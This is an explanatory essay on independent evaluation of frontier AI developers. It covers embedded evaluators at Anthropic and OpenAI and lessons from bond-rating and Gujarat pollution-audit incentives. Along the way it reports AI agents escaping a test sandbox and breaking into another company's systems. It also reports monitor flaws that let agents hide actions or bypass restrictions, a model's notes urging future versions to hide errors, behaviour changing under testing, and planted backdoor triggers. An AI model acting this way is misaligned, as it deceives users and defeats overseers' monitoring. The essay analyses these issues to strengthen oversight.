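The contract between the developer and the tester might not help much either. The GPT-2 agreement tightly limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited. Those terms mattered little when the partners were studying propaganda and bias. Under similar terms today, one wrong network setting could bankrupt a small non-profit evaluator, which might still not have enough money to compensate the victims.

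It would make more sense to put the cost of an accident on whoever controls the test environment, since that party can most cheaply keep the model away from real computers. If an evaluator controls it but could not pay for a serious accident, the developer could agree in advance to cover the rest, since it has the money and wants to sell the model. This would make each test more expensive for developers, and some might allow fewer tests.

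Stopping the tests also puts strangers at risk, because a model released during a halt has had less outside testing of its ability to break into computers. A halt of a few weeks to fix the test environments is easy to defend. If it lasted much longer while releases continued, the public would be exposed to models whose dangerous abilities might be discovered only after release.

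## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some outside testers work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and talk to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). No law required either company to do this. What evaluators are allowed to see and publish differs a good deal between the two companies, and even among OpenAI's own agreements.

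### How the pledges came about

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its Claude models.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve models more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the first step of his plan was to embed evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day that his company would match Anthropic. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

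On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise without giving them the same access as its employees.

In private, the companies were asking for more control than their leaders' statements implied. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved a right to approve reports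 by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

These replies leave much of the Reuters account unrefuted. A company that can approve a new firm's report has editorial control over it, and the right to redact can give it nearly as much control if it defines "confidential" broadly enough.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

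The incidents were probably the main cause of this. After its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI could not reassure many people just by reporting that its own tests now looked fine. Rivalry also helped, since Altman would have found it awkward to refuse what Amodei had just offered. The industry was also under political pressure. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, and California sued OpenAI in the same week as the November announcement. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit came too late to explain agreements that the parties were already negotiating in October, but fear of such suits may have played a part. OpenAI did say that the assessments support its commitments under the Accord.

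### Why a developer might open its files and fight over the report

The invented developer from the first section would lose 22 (in millions of dollars) by commissioning an audit. If an embedded evaluator works during training and causes no delay, the cost falls from 37 to

2 + (0.10 × 50) = 7

and with a benefit of 15 the developer comes out 8 ahead.

But evaluators with an employee's access will find more problems. If the chance of a bad finding rises from 10% to 30%, the cost becomes 2 + (0.30 × 50) = 17, and the developer loses 2. The developer can make the evaluation worthwhile again by limiting what the evaluator publishes. If this cuts the damage from a bad finding from 50 to 20, the cost falls to 2 + (0.30 × 20) = 8, and the developer gains 7.

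However, customers and governments will trust a report less if the company has edited it. If that lowers the benefit from 15 to 8, the gain disappears. A developer therefore wants as much control as it can have without people ceasing to believe the report. How much that is depends on how closely outsiders read the terms, so it matters a good deal that evaluators can publish them.

### Anthropic's three tiers

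Anthropic lets evaluators in because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information would help criminals, and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a trade in which outsiders get deep access and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

METR has the most access. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

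Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one.

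Anthropic defends the approval rule as a measure for the early stage of a relationship, while a new evaluator learns how the models work. New evaluators do make mistakes, and a false alarm about a biological weapon would be a serious one. But Anthropic could point out such mistakes by commenting on the draft, without also having the power to block a report that is correct.

In September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

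Accenture and Anthropic were already running a joint business group, announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, and Accenture would seem to fail that test. Anthropic's own conditions are that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might well meet them, since it is very large and could survive without Anthropic. But a firm can want to keep a client happy without depending on it, and the letter's rule addresses this problem better than Anthropic's conditions do.

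### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI made separate agreements with four organisations, each for a different job.

A six-person team from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining questions.

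METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It can query versions of the model saved during the run and read records of what the model did. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal for such assessments. In November, METR had only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

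Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without really doing the task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the laboratory's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

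Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire may make the models safer, but because it helps fix them, it is poorly placed to assess them independently.

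The table compares the three arrangements with the fullest published terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Number not given; OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | No fixed term reported | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Open to them | Internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's risk teams | Relevant code and training data, records of some training runs, versions of models saved during training | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
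| Closed to them | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed models, periods and questions; anything OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Anything further, unless OpenAI agrees to a request |
| Access to staff | Employees may talk to them as to a colleague on alignment risk | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
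| Who sets the scope | METR controls its methods and criteria | Apollo and OpenAI agree it | Transluce and OpenAI agree it; OpenAI decides on any extension |
| Redaction rights | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
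| Right to describe redactions | Yes, including whether they were justified | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Conflict rules | No equity or financial dependence; the team works apart from other METR staff | Disclosure of conflicts, and cool-off periods | OpenAI screens staff for conflicts; Transluce accepts no payment |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine, or give each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Different terms suit different jobs, since someone checking a set of tests doesn't need every training record. OpenAI's influence over what the assessors examine is harder to defend. If Apollo finds no subversion in the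 models and periods it agreed with OpenAI, readers learn little about the other models, one of which may well have a problem.

Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI mentioned its commitments under the Accord but not the stronger promise of 12 September. He is right, judging by the published terms. OpenAI has kept the promise it made at the White House, but a later phase would have to go much further to keep Altman's.

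### What two researchers found in three weeks

A smaller exercise provides the best evidence so far that embedding evaluators is worthwhile. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit safety group, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff.

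OpenAI's external evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents, which write and run software, get past security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. An outsider with only an account would have been very unlikely to find the first vulnerability, because customers do not see the monitor.

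OpenAI told the researchers that it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the repairs. Their findings apply to the system as it stood on 21 July, which OpenAI was already expanding. Two people found serious flaws in three weeks, which is a good result for that amount of work, but it may also mean that the flaws were easy to find and that more remain.

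OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive details. The researchers could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers of the summary could not tell whether it left out a few lines of code or a whole class of faults. The later agreements improved on this by including a right to describe redactions.

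Three researchers conducting a separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and far more records than they could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Access to every record is much less useful to evaluators who have time to read only a small part of them.

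### Secrets that are also evidence

A company and its evaluator can both act in good faith and still disagree about what to publish, because the same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a developer designs a model that does more of its reasoning internally and writes less of it down. The design could be very valuable to a competitor. It would also weaken any safeguard that relies on reading the model's chain of thought, so an evaluator could not fully explain the risk without describing the design.

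Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details when the need justifies it, after internal approval. This is sensible, but METR may not know that a detail exists and so be unable to ask for it.

Companies worry that secrets could leak through the evaluators themselves as well as through published reports. Measures under discussion in October included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but few people can do this job, and an evaluator who has seen two companies can recognise when one is being unusually careless. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a compromise in which METR can work with several developers, but its six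 people at Anthropic do not share what they see, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Each outsider with access also gives thieves another person to target. When METR tests an unreleased model, it gives the model an animal codename and allows only the researchers on that evaluation to see its output (METR, 2026). These precautions have limits, and in one of two security incidents that METR disclosed in August, attackers stole a key that gave access to AI models. The models were already public, so the theft exposed no developer's secrets, but it shows that attackers are trying to get access. On-site devices reduce this risk, but they slow the work and make it easier for the company to watch.

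Legal privilege is a harder obstacle. It keeps confidential communications between a company and its lawyers out of court, and showing them to an outsider can destroy that protection. A company therefore has a good reason to withhold them even from an evaluator it trusts. But lawyers often direct the internal inquiry after a serious incident, so the most candid account of what went wrong may be privileged. A company that expects a lawsuit could also send more of its safety discussions through lawyers, and the evaluator would find it hard to tell whether the company was being cautious or hiding something. An evaluator can partly work around this by reconstructing the incident from system logs, which don't become privileged just because a lawyer has read them. The logs will show what an agent did, but they may not show which manager had been warned.

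The rules for redaction matter most in these disputes. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo or remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The promise is useful, but OpenAI may still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so the public could read that Apollo found a problem without being able to verify it.

Transluce's agreement goes further and bars it from publishing any results on internal-only models. Yet a company may give its most capable agents to its own staff long before it sells them, and Tom's Guide describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as internal. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives do not settle. The committee can put pressure on management, but the public will have to trust it to do so.

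### What employees may say, and to whom

Documents rarely record that a test was rushed or that a manager dismissed a warning. Employees know these things, and an evaluator needs to hear them from people who don't fear losing their jobs. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, by contrast, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo speaks with, and Apollo must go through the company to follow up on anything confidential, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

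Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks during training. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds one, publish the finding subject to the usual redactions. If the records are missing or out of scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

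This rule is reasonable in that an engineer can be mistaken or know only half the story, and publishing a rumour would be unfair to the company. But OpenAI could protect itself by replying to the claim in the same report. The rule also affects what employees say in interviews. Management learns from a request for attestation that somebody has talked about the monitor, and if only four people knew about it, management can probably guess who. An engineer who foresees this may decide to talk about something else.

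Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, has also objected that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, where staff discuss problems informally. The source for this is *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, Pravda.ru's rewrite of an NPR story. Pravda.ru is an unreliable outlet, so the details need some caution. In the same article, OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

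Anthropic had also said in September that no standards existed, and a month later it gave METR much freer access to staff. So the lack of standards explains why the two companies' terms differ, but it did not prevent OpenAI from offering better terms.

Free access can also bias evaluators toward the company. Over months in a shared office, evaluators and staff come to like each other. An evaluator hears every day why a shortcut was necessary and how hard everyone is working, and may start to judge the company by its intentions. Some evaluators will hope for a job there. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for a government that can compel the bank to cooperate, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

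OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods in its protocols. These delay moves between the evaluator and the company, which addresses the hope of a job but not friendship. Rotating the evaluators would help with friendship, as would having colleagues who have never visited the office review the draft. Anthropic's confidentiality wall makes such a review harder, because METR's other staff may not see the evidence.

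### The wish to be invited back

Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the current review, and SecureBio knows this as it writes. Transluce is in a similar position with its follow-up in 2027. This gives even an honest evaluator a reason to describe a problem more mildly when unsure whether it is serious.

METR's record at Anthropic is encouraging. In the spring of 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was judging the argument, and Anthropic's conclusion could still be true. Anthropic planned changes to its report, and METR (2026) published the original review beside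 an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

So at least one developer has rewarded an evaluator that criticised it in public. But METR is probably the best-known organisation in the field, and after the summer's incidents Anthropic needed an evaluator that people would trust. A little-known group could not count on the same treatment. METR also criticised a written argument, which Anthropic could answer by writing a better one. Nobody has yet seen how a developer treats an evaluator whose findings make it abandon a profitable model.

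Evaluators can protect themselves to some extent by publishing the conditions they work under. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. These rights place little burden on OpenAI if it behaves well, and they make a refusal visible to outsiders. They would be stronger if OpenAI could not replace one evaluator with another on less demanding terms, so evaluators have a reason to agree on minimum conditions. Transluce will document its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

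### Models that respond to a test

Even an evaluator who can freely choose documents and interviewees has to deal with a model that may act differently when tested. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, and that models could increasingly favour their graders' preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning went on. OpenAI has separately reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

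This can badly distort a test result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but only 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests in ten. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests should expect

(100 × 0.02) + (900 × 0.001) = 2 + 0.9 = 2.9

cases of misbehaviour, or about 0.3%. The true rate in ordinary use is nearly seven times as high. Running 100,000 tests would make the estimate more precise without making it any less wrong, because the error comes from the model's recognising the tests.

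The evaluator can try to make tests look more like ordinary work. This is hard for an outsider because real tasks inside a developer involve its own code, tools and half-finished projects. In its October proposal, METR therefore asks for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including the company's training code and simulation tools.

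Records of real use are even better evidence, because nobody set them up as a test. Evaluators rely on such records to answer Apollo's question about internal deployment. They can also compare versions of a model saved at different points in training. If misbehaviour becomes rarer in obvious tests but stays just as common in real work, the model has probably learned to recognise tests. The chain of thought may also include reasoning about whether the model is being observed, though a model that hides its errors might leave this out too.

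All of these methods depend on records that the developer keeps, so the flaw METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitor was serious. An agent that could hide hundreds of actions from the monitor could also have hidden them from anyone who later relied on the monitor's records. METR has since argued that developers should treat the tools that record AI systems' actions as security-critical infrastructure, because some systems have begun to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour.

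## Who picks and pays the auditor, in bond ratings and in Gujarat's pollution audits

Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator and pays it for the work. Companies in many other industries also choose and pay the people who check them, and researchers have studied how this arrangement affects the results. Bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are probably its best-known failure. Soon afterwards, a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when someone else picks and pays the auditor.

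### How bond issuers shopped for ratings

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. A rating agency grades it by how likely the borrower is to repay. The bond's seller, called the issuer, usually chooses the agency and pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks also bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Few investors could examine the loans themselves, so they relied heavily on the grade.

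Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, worries that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of this period, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Her warning appears in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that each agency has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a weak security the top grade. An issuer that has to accept the first opinion it gets will receive an undeserved top grade one time in five. If it can ask three agencies and publish only the best answer, the chance that at least one of them errs in its favour is

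1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

or almost half. (This assumes that the agencies make their mistakes independently. If all three used the same faulty method, the issuer would gain less by asking around.) Investors see one honest opinion and never learn of the two that the issuer rejected. An issuer gains most from shopping when honest experts disagree, which is bad news for AI, where evaluators have few settled methods.

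A rating agency that loses business by being strict also has a reason to become less honest. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest some agencies gave in to this pressure. In one of them, Griffin and Tang studied an agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts, often mortgages. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Since both teams worked for the same agency, commercial pressure explains the gap better than a lack of expertise does.

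Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Their study covers companies rather than mortgage securities, but it points to the same cause.

If investors paid for all ratings, an agency might struggle to fund careful work, because a rating is expensive to produce but almost free to copy once it has been shared. In AI, many of the people who need protection would never be customers.

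The reforms that followed mostly left issuers choosing and paying their rating agencies. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the agencies that issuers would have to pay for ratings up front. An agency could then give a low grade without losing that fee, but the issuer could still take its next bond to another agency. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, restricted the other services an agency could sell to the companies it rated. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in ratings or any other field, that fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

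### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting plants, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie helped to fund the experiment.)

An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. A plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

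However, the plant chose the auditor and negotiated the price. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees, then around $800. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people in the business said a report could be bought for 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The Board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the Board wasn't acting on them.

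Gujarat's audit system had both rotation and the threat of losing a licence, so this history should worry anyone who hopes to make AI auditors independent mainly through those two measures.

### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 233 randomly chosen plants used the new system and the other 240 kept the old one.

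Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to use. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew their readings might be checked, but not at which plants.

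In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so the bonus didn't raise the total bill.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. The table compares the two groups, using percentages calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

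| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False compliance (the difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

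Under the old system, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings, and the new system cut this by about four-fifths. For particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of auditors' readings at plants under the old system fell between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Auditors who made up a number seem to have preferred one just under the limit, perhaps because it looked more believable than a very low one.

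Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new system. So the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

### Whether plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%, but Duflo and colleagues do not express it that way. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall reduction. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard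 deviations, though the researchers have good reasons to think those readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The Board's penalties explain this fairly well. It threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found pollution above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, so it had little reason to clean up.

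Fixing AI auditors' incentives may achieve little if nobody acts on a bad report. A developer that expects only a letter after a bad finding is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant slightly over the pollution limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the new system's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions, especially about the harm from pollution.

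### Which part of the package worked

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system got all the changes at once. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some changes probably don't work alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no risk of a repeat measurement could keep the extra money and invent the readings as before. With repeat measurements but no random assignment, an auditor would still benefit from being known among plants as lenient.

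The evidence about the bonus is weaker. Under the new system, reported pollution fell through the first year, presumably because plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, with no similar jump under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest even after the other changes, but something else could have changed at the same time.

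Repeat measurements may also have helped. Auditors of plants under the old system reported more accurately after someone unexpectedly rechecked one of their other plants. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or the central pool, the two parts people most often propose for AI.

### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but it needed the High Court's permission and did not take effect until January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the Board's officials can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit, according to J-PAL.

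As of 2019, the Board had still not begun repeating measurements on site, and its officials checked the audit reports instead. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. The state had adopted the assignment of auditors and the fixed fee, but not the repeat visits that helped keep auditors honest in the experiment.

Later results are discouraging. India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined reports on 26 large industrial units from 2017 to 2019. The office's *Other important issues* describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and data from the Board's inspections and continuous monitors. It concludes that the scheme's purpose "is defeated", mainly because the reports left out total emissions and the public could not read them. The findings show that an assigned auditor can still produce a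 poor report when the regulator asks for the wrong measurements and doesn't follow up on gaps. They don't prove that random assignment failed, because the office did not compare assigned auditors with hired ones.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on similar schemes but kept their old rules, under which plants certified their own compliance. Neither had a system of outside auditors to reform. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns, so auditees may still pay their auditors in some form.

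### Pooled money for AI evaluators

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay AI evaluators, so that developers no longer pay them directly. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. It is a more demanding reform than most current proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to verify AI developers. Under those proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their verifier, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out. (AI Frontiers favours mandatory insurance as the cure.)

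Paying evaluators from a pool would not be enough if developers could still choose them, because an evaluator that wanted more work would still need to please developers. A public body would also have to assign the evaluators, preferably at random, as in Gujarat. Random assignment would also protect developers, because an official could not send an unfriendly evaluator to a company that the government disliked.

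The invented developer from the first section shows how much the choice is worth. Its figures, in millions of dollars, were a fee of 2, a delay costing 30, a 10% chance of a finding that would cost 50, and a benefit of 15. If it finds a lenient auditor who cuts the chance of a bad finding to 2%, it saves

(0.10 − 0.02) × 50 = 4

or twice the fee. It would choose the lenient auditor even at double the price.

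Now suppose that a pool pays for the audit, every developer contributes whether or not it accepts one, and a public body assigns a stricter auditor with a 30% chance of a bad finding. The audit now costs this developer

30 + (0.30 × 50) = 45

and with a benefit of 15 it would lose 30 by accepting, compared with 22 before. Better audits are less attractive to the company, so a voluntary scheme of this kind would probably attract few developers. If the auditor works during training and causes no delay, the cost falls to 15, the same as the benefit. The developer would then accept if the auditor's independence made customers even slightly more willing to trust the report.

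Gujarat could assign auditors because the law already required plants to have an audit. But between a quarter and just over a third of the plants filed no report in each year of the experiment, and the new system made no clear difference to that share. Some plants disputed that the rule covered them, and others had closed or took the risk. An AI scheme would need a clear rule about which models it covered and a penalty for refusing. If it remained voluntary, developers should at least have to accept the audit before they learn who will do it. Otherwise, they could shop for a lenient evaluator by withdrawing whenever they drew a strict one.

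The pool also needs secure funding. If developers can stop contributing after an unfavourable report, evaluators will depend on their goodwill much as they do now. A compulsory levy or contributions promised several years ahead would prevent this.

### Too few evaluators

In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, and the new system attracted more auditors than it needed. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and no single team has all the expertise, so assigning testers at random might send biologists to test a model's hacking ability.

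A public body could keep a separate list of evaluators for each kind of work, but some lists might have only two or three names. Developers could then guess which evaluator they would get and try to stay on good terms with all of them. Rules against conflicts of interest would shorten the lists further, since many of the best evaluators already work with a developer.

But assignment can help even if only one evaluator is on the list. The developer still can't dismiss the evaluator, delay its payment or offer the next job to someone more agreeable, so the evaluator has less reason to fear losing access. Taking these powers away from the developer matters more than choosing the evaluator at random. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that auditors might serve for more than a year if they need time to learn a client's business. Longer terms would suit AI, because an evaluator that starts afresh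 with every model wastes much of its time learning the developer's tools.

Better pay may also bring more people into the field. It clearly attracted auditors in Gujarat, but they were already trained and certified, and a pool for AI would have to pay for training as well. Starting with one or two kinds of risk that several groups can already audit would be reasonable.

### Measuring a model's danger twice

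Repeat measurements were possible in Gujarat because a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney a few days later. No such instrument exists for measuring a model's danger. If one team gets a model to help with a cyberattack and another fails, the second may have been careless, or it may have tried different but equally sensible methods. Paying evaluators a bonus for agreeing with one another could also lead them to copy each other's methods and miss the same faults.

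Part of an AI audit can still be repeated. If the developer saves the exact version that the evaluator tested, another team can run the same tests with the same settings and check whether the results match. It can also check whether the evaluator ran every test it claimed to run. These checks would catch invented or selectively reported results, which were the main problem in Gujarat, but not badly designed tests.

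Planted faults could help test whether evaluators are diligent. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires a checker secretly changes something and sees whether the checker reports it. To apply this to AI, a public body could have a developer train a hidden fault into a copy of a model, such as a phrase that switches off its safeguards, and give that copy to the evaluator. An evaluator that misses most planted faults should lose work or pay. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so a good score would show that the evaluator was diligent but not that the model was safe.

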